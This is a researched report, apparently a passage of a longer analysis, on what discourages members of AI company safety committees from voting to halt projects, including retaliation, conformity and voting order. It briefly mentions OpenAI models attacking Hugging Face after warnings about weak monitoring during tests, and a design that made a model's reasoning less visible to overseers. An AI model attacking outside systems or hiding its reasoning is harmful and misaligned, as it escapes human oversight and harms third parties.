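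A judge gets little in return for dissenting. The same court never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in the sample. The Supreme Court was, however, more likely to take a case with a dissent (9.0%) than one without (1.7%). An objector on a company's committee could benefit similarly if a recorded objection made the board more likely to examine the project.

If future dealings discourage dissent, judges should dissent less in small courts, where any two of them sit together more often. Epstein and colleagues compared 12 regional courts from 1990 to 2006 and found that courts with 10% more judges had about 6.5% more dissents, after adjusting for workload and political differences. Courts with a 10% heavier caseload had about 7% fewer dissents.

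A more direct test came when Congress split the Fifth Circuit, a court with 25 judges, into courts of 13 and 12. The dissent rate averaged 3.6% in the old court and 1.7% in the two new ones. This drop is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because ten of the 25 judges had joined only in 1980, so for most of the years before the split the court had been nearly as small as its successors. Caseloads also rose over the same period, and once the researchers accounted for them, the number of judges had no significant effect. The remaining evidence is a comparison of 12 courts that differ in many ways, so the effect of court size is plausible but uncertain.

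It is also hard to tell how many disagreements the judges kept to themselves. Epstein and colleagues imagine a court with five Republican and seven Democratic appointees. A judge who sits with two colleagues from the other party disagrees with them in 40% of cases but dissents in only a quarter of those. Dissents then appear in about 8% of the court's cases, close to the share in the real sample. The share would be the same if such a judge disagreed in only 10% of cases and always dissented. If a safety committee's members seldom vote to halt, they could likewise be withholding many objections or none.

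The wish to avoid dissent can also help a worried minority. If one judge feels strongly about a case and the other two only lean the other way, one of them may give in to keep the peace, perhaps hoping that the first judge will do the same in a later case. Ruth might get her way about the passwords like this if the colleagues who favour approval don't much mind. This is less likely if one of them has promised Paul a launch date. Agreement is also easy when nobody feels strongly. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012), in *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?*, argue that when a case has small ideological stakes, even slight dissent aversion is likely to make the decision unanimous. In the model above, this is a case with a low b. A safety committee may be in the same position when a danger is serious but seems remote to all its members.

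### Collusion rings in computer science

Some computer scientists have organised schemes for exchanging favours. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes groups of researchers who tell one another which papers they have submitted to a conference, volunteer to review those papers and give them high scores. Some members temporarily changed their names in the conference's online system during discussions, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

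Littman found collusion rings in artificial intelligence and machine learning, and in computer architecture, the design of computer hardware. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021), three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of them, and many more scholars contacted Littman after the article appeared. These reports show that the rings exist, including in the field AI companies hire from, but not how common they are.

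*Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) defines one kind of ring as a cycle in which each reviewer reviews a paper written by the next, and the last reviews a paper written by the first. If they all give favourable reviews, every paper in the cycle has a good chance of acceptance whatever its merit. The paper treats prevention as the problem of assigning reviewers to papers without creating such a cycle.

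A conference with thousands of reviewers has room to avoid circular review assignments, but a small committee may not. Suppose all seven members run projects and another member reviews each one. A chain that runs from Ruth to her reviewer, then to that person's reviewer, and so on must soon return to someone already in it, forming a circle. The members don't need a secret agreement to go easy on each other, because they can see from the schedule who will review whom. The committee can break the circle only by including a reviewer who has no projects of her own.

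### The vote to remove Sam Altman

The best-documented vote at an AI company took place on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The vote was about an executive rather than a project, and Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). But one of the voters, Ilya Sutskever, was also OpenAI's chief scientist and had to keep working with Altman's staff.

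Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which failed in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) reports his testimony that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he prepared a 52-page document on what he considered Altman's dishonesty. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had not sent it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about his removal.

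Sutskever also said he had waited because removal did not seem feasible until several directors left and most of the remaining board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. In the model's terms, he held back while π was close to zero. By November the board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so a majority for removal needed all four of the others, including Sutskever.

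He seems to have badly underestimated c. He testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. At a staff meeting after the firing, at least two of them asked him whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to The Information. More than 500 of about 770 employees soon signed a letter demanding that the board resign. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported that they threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. The number of signatures reached at least 725, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

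Employees may have signed for reasons other than loyalty to Altman. Abrams (2023) noted in a Fortune newsletter that the firing had nearly ended a deal that would have let employees sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. And once most of the office had signed, an employee who refused would have had to explain the refusal to colleagues. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees privately thought the board was wrong.

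The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. That Monday he apologised on social media and signed the letter himself. He later voted to reinstate Altman, who returned within days.

Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), though it looks as if he gave in to his colleagues. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him telling the court, "I felt like I put my life into it." If he sincerely believed that nearly everyone would leave, the consequences of the firing had changed, and he could have reversed himself without caring what anyone thought of him. His second vote would then have been as independent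 as his first, by the definition used here.

He could have had other motives. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, though he testified that he hadn't worried about losing his shares that weekend. He was also recalling events from more than two years before, in a case where the company he partly owned was the defendant.

Toner is a useful comparison to Sutskever because she faced the same threat from the staff but did not work among them. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent, and Sutskever strongly disagreed. Toner held out longer than he did, which fits an effect of expected future dealings. But they also disagreed about how bad the loss of the company would be, so the comparison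 can't separate the effect of c from that of b.

Either way, the vote damaged Sutskever's relationships. Brockman said that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" before it. WIRED reports that they tried to repair the friendship, but Sutskever has been estranged from both Brockman and Altman since. A reviewer at OpenAI who remembers that week might reasonably conclude that taking back an unpopular vote doesn't repair the relationships it damaged. However, halting one model would be a much smaller matter than firing the chief executive, and most projects don't have 700 employees ready to resign over them.

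### Does trust make criticism easier?

Repeated dealings could also make Ruth more willing to object. After six years, Paul knows she isn't trying to undermine him, so she can be blunt where a stranger would have to be careful. If they quarrel, they have time to make up. She will also be around when his plan goes wrong, so she has a reason to fix it.

The model can account for this because it multiplies Ruth's loss or gain at each later meeting. If Paul is forgiving and she loses only 0.1 each time, c falls from 3.95 to about 0.8, and at even odds on the other members' votes she would vote to halt for any b above 2.5. If he is grateful to her for catching the flaw, c is negative, and expecting many more meetings with him gives her more reason to speak.

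US Supreme Court justices often dissent, even though all nine sit together in every case for years or decades and so should have the most to lose from a quarrel. Epstein and colleagues found dissents in about 62% of the Court's cases, compared with about 8% of published decisions in the courts of appeals. The Court's size explains only part of this gap, because having nine judges instead of three would only about double the rate.

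But trust probably doesn't explain why the justices dissent so often. They got on badly in the 1940s and again in the 1970s and 1980s, and well in other periods, and the frequency of dissents doesn't appear to have changed accordingly. Epstein and colleagues attribute it to lighter workloads and to the greater influence a dissent can have in the highest court. They add that dissenting is easier where it is common, because it gives judges in the majority less cause for irritation and a dissenter often has allies. A safety committee could try to make dissent common too, though its members would still depend on access to one another's computers.

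Even on the Supreme Court, justices who changed their minds tended to move towards the majority. When Byron White began in the minority, he switched to the majority in 22.5% of cases, but when he began in the majority, he joined the dissenters in only 3.3%. Some of those switches surely came from honest persuasion, since a majority often has the better argument. But the figures are no evidence that long acquaintance made him more willing to dissent.

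Trust may encourage criticism more before a vote than during one, because Paul can still fix a flaw in his draft without losing face. If he doesn't fix it, Ruth has to choose between dropping the matter and repeating in front of the committee what she told him as a friend.

Sutskever's case shows that trust can also make people less careful. Most or all of the screenshots in his document came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, with whom he had discussed removing Altman for a long time. Their trust in each other evidently made it easier to share criticism of their boss. But Sutskever testified that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him and had not checked it with the other people involved, because it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. Two members of a safety committee who trust each other could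 encourage one another to raise a real danger, but they could also halt a safe project because of a story that neither had checked.

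## Fear of retaliation

Retaliation occurs when someone with power over a committee member harms her because of her objection or her vote. Paul can only stop doing Ruth favours, but a manager or executive can take away things she already has. Retaliation is hard to recognise because it depends on motive. An employer may have an unrelated reason for dismissing someone who objected, and from outside that dismissal would look the same as retaliation.

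Dismissal is the most visible form of retaliation, but the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also lists demotion, withheld promotion, a transfer of duties, a poor performance review, a bad reference and industry-wide blacklisting. At an AI company, Ruth's manager could give her computing budget to another team, take her off the research she joined the company to do, or stop inviting her to the meeting where colleagues decide what to test. An executive who appoints the committee, as OpenAI's does, could let her term run out.

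Milder punishments can still do a lot of damage, and they are harder to prove because managers reorganise teams all the time and can usually give a reason. If Ruth's manager leaves her out of meetings, she hears about fewer problems, and the committee loses some of what she would have noticed. A bad reference could make it harder for her to find work for years, because the field has so few employers.

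### Why rare punishment can silence people

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that she will lose her job if she votes to halt. On the invented scale used earlier, twenty slightly cooler dealings with Paul add up to a harm of about 4. If losing her job would be a harm of 400, a 1% risk of it also counts as 4, so that risk matters to her as much as all the awkwardness with Paul.

Ruth also has to guess the risk of retaliation, and she will tend to overestimate it from what she hears at work. People talk about a dismissal for months, but they rarely mention an objection that had no consequences. If 50 people objected safely and one lost her job, the true rate is about 2%. If Ruth has heard of the dismissal and only three of the safe objections, her estimate will be 25%. Keeping quiet won't correct that estimate, because she never finds out how her manager would have reacted.

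Punishment is common for some kinds of objection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that in 82% of cases where a named employee exposed fraud at a large American company, the employee alleged being fired, forced to resign or given significantly different duties. But those employees had accused their employers of a crime, and a committee member who votes against a project usually isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

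Retaliation is only one of the things people fear about speaking up. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. In explaining why, 30% mentioned fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% fear of damaging a relationship, and 22.5% fear of retaliation. The sample is too small to rank these reasons with confidence, but it suggests that employees could still withhold many objections even if a company prevented all retaliation.

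A quarter of the people in that study said that speaking up would have been pointless. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before its models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress about the warnings. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had told executives months before the attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests would put release dates at risk. This account mentions no punishment, but a colleague who watched this happen might not bother to object next time.

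People also bring habits of silence from earlier jobs. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that employees follow unwritten rules, such as never embarrassing the boss in front of others and never raising a problem without solid data. Belief in these rules helped predict who kept quiet, even after the researchers accounted for conditions in the current workplace. A new committee chair who sincerely invites criticism may therefore get little of it at first.

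Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, developed the standard measure of *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. Her questionnaire has seven statements, including one that the team often holds mistakes against people. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) reports her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, in which teams that scored higher were more likely to discuss errors and ask for feedback. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a team that handles criticism well will also come to feel safe.

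*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin et al., 2015) gives firmer evidence that even mild hostility can suppress useful information. In this experiment, 24 Israeli neonatal teams treated a mannequin that represented a sick premature baby. Some teams, chosen at random, first heard mildly rude remarks about the quality of Israeli medicine from a visiting expert who had no power over anyone's career. Those teams made worse diagnoses and carried out procedures less well, partly because their members shared less information and asked for less help.

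Fear also makes the number of recorded problems hard to interpret. When Edmondson compared eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report errors.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. He was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation and tested models for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their developers did not intend. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.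 She had also coined "pacing", a term for slowing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees took up in a petition that summer.

On 1 September The Information published an article about a design used in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI tried to find out who had leaked the details. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and found that they had used disappearing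 messages in their chats with him.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak wrote that he learned in a meeting with the company's head of safety that they no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard, and nobody put it in writing, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
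- Balesni wrote that OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied having shared any.
- Wang wrote that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. In the joint letter, the three added that she had opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

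Korbak and colleagues published the letter on 8 October, addressed to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that until the previous week staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to do so. They attributed this fear more to uncertainty than to the severity of the punishment. If conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They denied being the source of the article, which they said had undermined their own work, and asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

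OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

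OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, when, or which rule this broke. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, and their deletion destroys the evidence that might have settled the question. Both sides could be partly right. A company can find a real breach and punish it more harshly because the employee has been a nuisance. To detect that, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but never criticised its safety practices.

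In a letter led by Representative Greg Casar, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared and with whom, why that was a reason to fire them, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The claim that colleagues became afraid also relies on the accounts of three people who had just lost their jobs and no longer worked there. They didn't name any frightened colleagues or estimate how many there were. Some insiders still talked to Axios in November, so fear had not silenced everyone.

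All three were employees, and none of the accounts describes them as members of the SAG or as voting to halt a project. The dispute was about information that may have gone outside the company, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do to a SAG member who objected inside a meeting. But fear doesn't depend on the company's real motive. If Ruth worked there and knew only that two people who had investigated a serious safety failure were gone, she might think retaliation more likely, even if OpenAI had been entirely in the right. If OpenAI published the rule they broke, she could check whether she was about to break it too.

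The episode also casts doubt on how much reporting to the head of safety protects OpenAI's risk assessors. Korbak says the head of safety was in the meeting where Korbak lost his job.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, he chose to give up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

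Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have existed. The company removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, unless it had made the same promise in return. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns.

OpenAI's old terms for departing employees could also have weakened a reviewer who stayed. If an executive overruled her, she couldn't credibly threaten to resign and explain why. The threat to her equity may have deterred employees from speaking out even if OpenAI never carried it out, since an employee deciding whether to sign couldn't know that OpenAI wouldn't.

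In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes more than a dozen signatories. All those still at OpenAI signed anonymously. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that their complaints included broad confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement terms.

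OpenAI's changes addressed criticism more than confidentiality. In April 2024 it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The 2026 dismissals raised the same difficulty. A company has good reasons to keep its model designs secret, but safety staff may need to discuss them with outside experts to find out whether the designs are dangerous.

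### Experiments with signed reviews

Journals usually hide reviewers' names from authors, partly so that reviewers can criticise a powerful scientist without fear. If that fear softens their judgement, making them sign their reviews should produce kinder ones. Several medical journals have tested this by randomly choosing which reviewers had to sign.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported the trial most relevant to safety review in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998). They inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a review. On average, the reviewers spotted two of the eight, and those who had to sign their reviews reported about as many as those who didn't.

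Van Rooyen and colleagues then tested signed reviews on real submissions to the *British Medical Journal*. They sent 125 papers to two reviewers each and told the authors the name of only one (*Effect of Open Peer Review on Quality of Reviews and on Reviewers' Recommendations*, 1999). The named and anonymous reviews did not differ significantly in quality or in their recommendations. But 35% of the reviewers asked to reveal their names declined to take part, compared with 23% of the others. In a later trial at the same journal, where signed reviews might appear on the web, 55% of the people approached declined (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010).

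Walsh and colleagues (2000) reported in *Open Peer Review*, a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, that signed reviews were more courteous and of higher quality, and that reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication. About a quarter of the journal's reviewers had refused to sign, so they were not in the trial. They may have been the reviewers with the most to fear, in which case the trial would understate the effect of being identified.

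The refusals are the most useful result for a company. If objecting under their own names seems dangerous, frightened reviewers may stay off the committee, and those who remain will look frank. The trials probably understate the pressure on an employee, because most authors had no power over the people reviewing them. The trials were also in medicine, where reviewing customs differ from those in AI. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of recent participants in leading machine learning conferences, about a third feared being identified as reviewers if reviews became public. Senior researchers were as worried as junior ones.

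### The OpenReview leak

In November 2025 many machine learning reviewers lost their anonymity because of a bug in OpenReview, the website that the field's largest conferences use for peer review. The bug revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior scientists who recommend a decision on each paper). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of it on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then, as ICLR (2025) reported in its *Response to Security Incident*, someone had collected and was circulating the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference. The next morning the organisers found a user posting reviewers' names in public comments on 600 papers.

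ICLR's investigation found that people who had neither written nor reviewed the papers harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The conference also learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. In its retrospective, ICLR wrote that the threats, harassment and attempts at collusion had left reviewers "feeling pressured to change their scores".

It is unclear how many reviewers gave in. ICLR had reports that people had been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so it could not trust any score changed during the discussion. It froze the discussion, restored every review and score to what it was before the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair. This removed the changes made under pressure, but also those made because an author had answered a criticism well. The public ratings for 2026 are the restored ones, as *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less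 Than It Used To* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't use them to look for changes after the leak.

Even a complete record of changed scores would be hard to interpret, because reviewers often revise their scores during normal discussion. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* estimates that the noise in reviewers' ratings at the 2023 conference fell from 2.73 in the week the reviews came out to 1.31 in the final ratings. A researcher would have to separate the effect of threats from this ordinary convergence. ICLR found that its 2026 acceptance decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years. This suggests that its repairs worked for the conference as a whole, but not that every reviewer resisted the threats.

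The same leak did much less harm to reviewing in computational linguistics. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews, so the leak could have influenced only a few late ones. Authors could still have taken revenge on those reviewers. The field's main association, ACL, therefore threatened anyone who used the leaked names with penalties including rejection without review and bans of several years. ICLR banned members of its own community who had made threats or tried to collude, and rejected their papers.

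On a company's committee, Paul knows who the reviewers are without a leak. He also has less need to threaten anyone, since the executive who wants his project may already control Ruth's pay. But many of the ICLR cases came from people outside the research community, who could make threats without having to face the reviewer at work the next day.

### What anti-retaliation rules cover

Most rules against retaliation protect people who report that someone has broken a law or policy. Ruth's vote to halt Paul's plan may involve no such report, because the plan can be dangerous without violating either. Even where a rule covers her, it may not help much if she has to prove what her manager was thinking.

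| Rule | Does it cover an ordinary dissenting vote? | Who must prove the motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) | Not expressly; it covers reports of breaches of the policy | Not stated |
| University of Alabama's biosafety committee rules | Yes | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the member's reasons disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation | The employee shows that her disclosure contributed; the company must then prove it would have acted anyway |
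| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, if she objects to something she reasonably believes is illegal or a specific danger to the public | Mainly the employee |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | No; they cover reports of breaches | The employer, once the employee shows a report and a harm |

Anthropic's 2025 policy banned retaliation against staff who reported breaches of the policy, and allowed them to report anonymously. Anthropic also planned a way for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to reach the board, and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But an employee who thinks a release is reckless has no breach to report if the release meets every requirement. Removing a commitment from the policy also narrows the protection. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, so an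 employee could no longer report a decision to continue as a breach of that promise.

The University of Alabama protects its biosafety committee more directly. Faculty, staff and administrators may not pressure, intimidate, retaliate against or override members over their decisions on approvals, containment levels or safety requirements. This protects members who vote to halt work, even if no one has broken a rule. Offenders may face disciplinary review and lose their research privileges, and the university warns that it could lose federal funding. It also requires faculty members of the committee to have tenure, which protects them from dismissal but not from losing laboratory space or being denied a promotion. The vice president for research still has authority over the committee and appoints its members, and it is unclear from the published rules how a member would prove that a later setback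 was a punishment.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a group like the SAG would probably qualify, but an outside member who isn't an employee probably wouldn't. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

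A vote without reasons discloses nothing, so Ruth would be safer if she wrote down that the agent could reach its own passwords and explained what might happen as a result. Her colleagues might already know about the passwords. In a 2023 case about a bar called Kolla's, the California Supreme Court held that telling an employer about a violation it already knows of can still count as a disclosure under the state's general whistleblower law. Courts might read SB 53 the same way, but none appears to have ruled on this.

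The cautious wording that helps a lone sceptic inside a committee may not qualify for legal protection under SB 53. "We cannot rule out a disaster" may be enough to trigger safeguards under OpenAI's framework, but a court might not accept it as reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. SB 53's list of protected disclosures also does not include conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR. Even if the three former OpenAI employees were right about why the company fired them, this part of the law might not have protected those conversations.

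SB 53 is more helpful on motive, because an employee doesn't have to prove that the company intended to retaliate. She has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in what happened to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. In 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a federal law protecting financial whistleblowers doesn't require proof of retaliatory intent either. The case was brought by Trevor Murray, a UBS analyst who had to certify that his research was independent. He told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant it, and the bank dismissed him in 2012. In 2025, thirteen years after he lost his job, an appeals court overturned his award for the second time because of the instructions given to the jury.

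Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of its AI Act. An employee who shows that she made such a report and then suffered harm does not have to prove that the report was the reason, because the employer must justify what it did. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not appear to contain its own whistleblower rule, but the state's general whistleblower law protects employees who object to a dangerous activity as well as those who report one. Objecting is closer to what a dissenting committee member does. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but it does not appear to have become law.

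A company could write a stronger rule by combining Alabama's coverage with California's burden of proof. If a member lost her job, budget or place on the committee within a year of a halt vote, the company would have to show that it would have done the same without the vote. But a poor reviewer who expected dismissal could cast a halt vote to become harder to remove. The rule would also not help members who mainly fear that colleagues will see them as troublemakers.

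## Speaking order and ballot secrecy

Legal protection helps a member after she has objected, but whether she objects at all depends partly on procedures a committee can change quickly, such as the order in which members speak and who sees their votes.

### A meeting, step by step

Ruth arrives believing that the agent can reach the passwords and that the project should stop, but nobody asks her to write this down. The chair invites Omar, the most senior engineer, to speak first, and he calls the plan solid. Two more members agree. Each time, Ruth finds it a little more awkward to say that the plan is dangerous and has a little more reason to wonder whether she has misread it. The discussion stays on the points Omar raised. The chair then sums up that everyone seems broadly comfortable, so anyone who disagrees now has to contradict the chair as well. The members vote in turn around the table.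 Ruth votes sixth and approves, and the minutes record seven approvals.

Those minutes appear to record seven separate judgements, but Ruth could have approved for very different reasons. If Omar explained that the passwords open nothing outside a test network, she *learned* something, and the committee is better informed. If he gave no reason but she assumed that three colleagues must know something she didn't, she *copied* them. She now sincerely thinks the plan is safe, but her vote adds no information to theirs. If she still thinks the plan is dangerous and approved it to avoid a scene, she *complied* and withheld her objection from the committee.

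### Agreeing with an obvious mistake

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed how readily people go along with a group. He asked small groups of male students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real subject's turn. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the groups, 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of those 12 rounds, although about a quarter of them never did.

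Some subjects told Asch afterwards that they had come to think the majority was right, while others said they had known it was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. When subjects could write their answers down instead of saying them aloud, errors fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that much of the effect was compliance. When one other person in the group gave the correct answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level.

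Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries. They found that conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s. People conformed more when the majority was larger, when it wasn't made up of outsiders, and when the right answer was harder to see. The effect is still substantial. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated the line test with 210 people in Switzerland. Participants had an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they were paid for correct answers.

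Nobody gets hurt if one of Asch's students misjudges a line, and the students had little to lose by disagreeing with people they might never see again. Ruth has a much better reason to speak, but also much more to fear from speaking. She also can't be as sure about a containment plan as the students could be about a line, which makes her more likely to copy the others.

### Copying a mistake without any pressure

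Suppose seven members vote in turn and care only about being right. Before reading the plan, each thinks it is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each member's reading is correct 80% of the time. The first two approve. The third sees a danger, but she should approve anyway, because two readings in favour outweigh her one against. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the committee approves the plan unanimously based on only two readings.

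Both of those readings will be wrong 4% of the time. If the first two members split, a later pair can start the same kind of chain. Assuming that a member who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own reading, the committee gets the wrong answer about 6.3% of the time. If the same seven people vote simultaneously, the majority is wrong about 3.3% of the time.

Voting in turn therefore nearly doubles the error rate here, even though nobody is afraid or dishonest, because the committee never hears what the later members saw. A discussion before the vote would fix this if the members described their own readings.

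### The FDA changes its voting order

Until 2007, members of the FDA's drug advisory panels voted aloud one at a time, in seating order. In 1999 one panel member, Dr Katona, had to vote first on whether the agency should approve Vioxx as a painkiller, and told the chair, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its heart risks.

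From August 2007 the panels voted simultaneously. The FDA (2008) explained in its guidance on voting procedures that early votes might create "momentum" and sway later ones, perhaps without the members noticing. Under the guidance, the chair should draw out everyone's views before the vote and allow no discussion of the question during it. The panel then reads each member's name and vote into the public record, so the votes don't stay secret.

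Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, compared 10,466 votes from before and after the change. Unanimity became much less common, but that alone doesn't prove that members had been following each other, since the later drugs might have been harder to judge. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model that used the simultaneous votes to estimate how often members agree when they can't see each other's votes, and the exact sequence of the earlier votes to estimate how much seeing them increased agreement.

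They estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but that this changed only about 9% of the votes cast in turn. With about 13 people voting on each question, that is roughly one changed vote per question, which would affect the outcome only when the panel was closely divided.

Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be influenced (55% against 38%). If worry about future dealings were the main cause, regular members would probably have been influenced more, because they had to keep meeting each other. Newham and Midjord also estimate that regular members had the most accurate information, so temporary members may have followed the others because they felt less sure of themselves, which looks more like copying than compliance. However, the model assumes that members treat earlier votes as evidence, so it can't identify a member who disagreed with the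 earlier votes but followed them anyway.

*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a panel member who may have voted against his own view to go along with earlier voters. In 2003 his panel was deciding whether it could dismiss a side effect of a lung drug. He said that, as he read the question, everyone should answer no. He then voted yes, on condition that the company did follow-up work, "to go along with what I have heard here so far". The vote was unanimous. At another meeting, the last voter pointed out that the count was five to two and that his vote could not change the result, and the room laughed. In the model of future dealings used earlier, his chance of being pivotal had fallen to zero.

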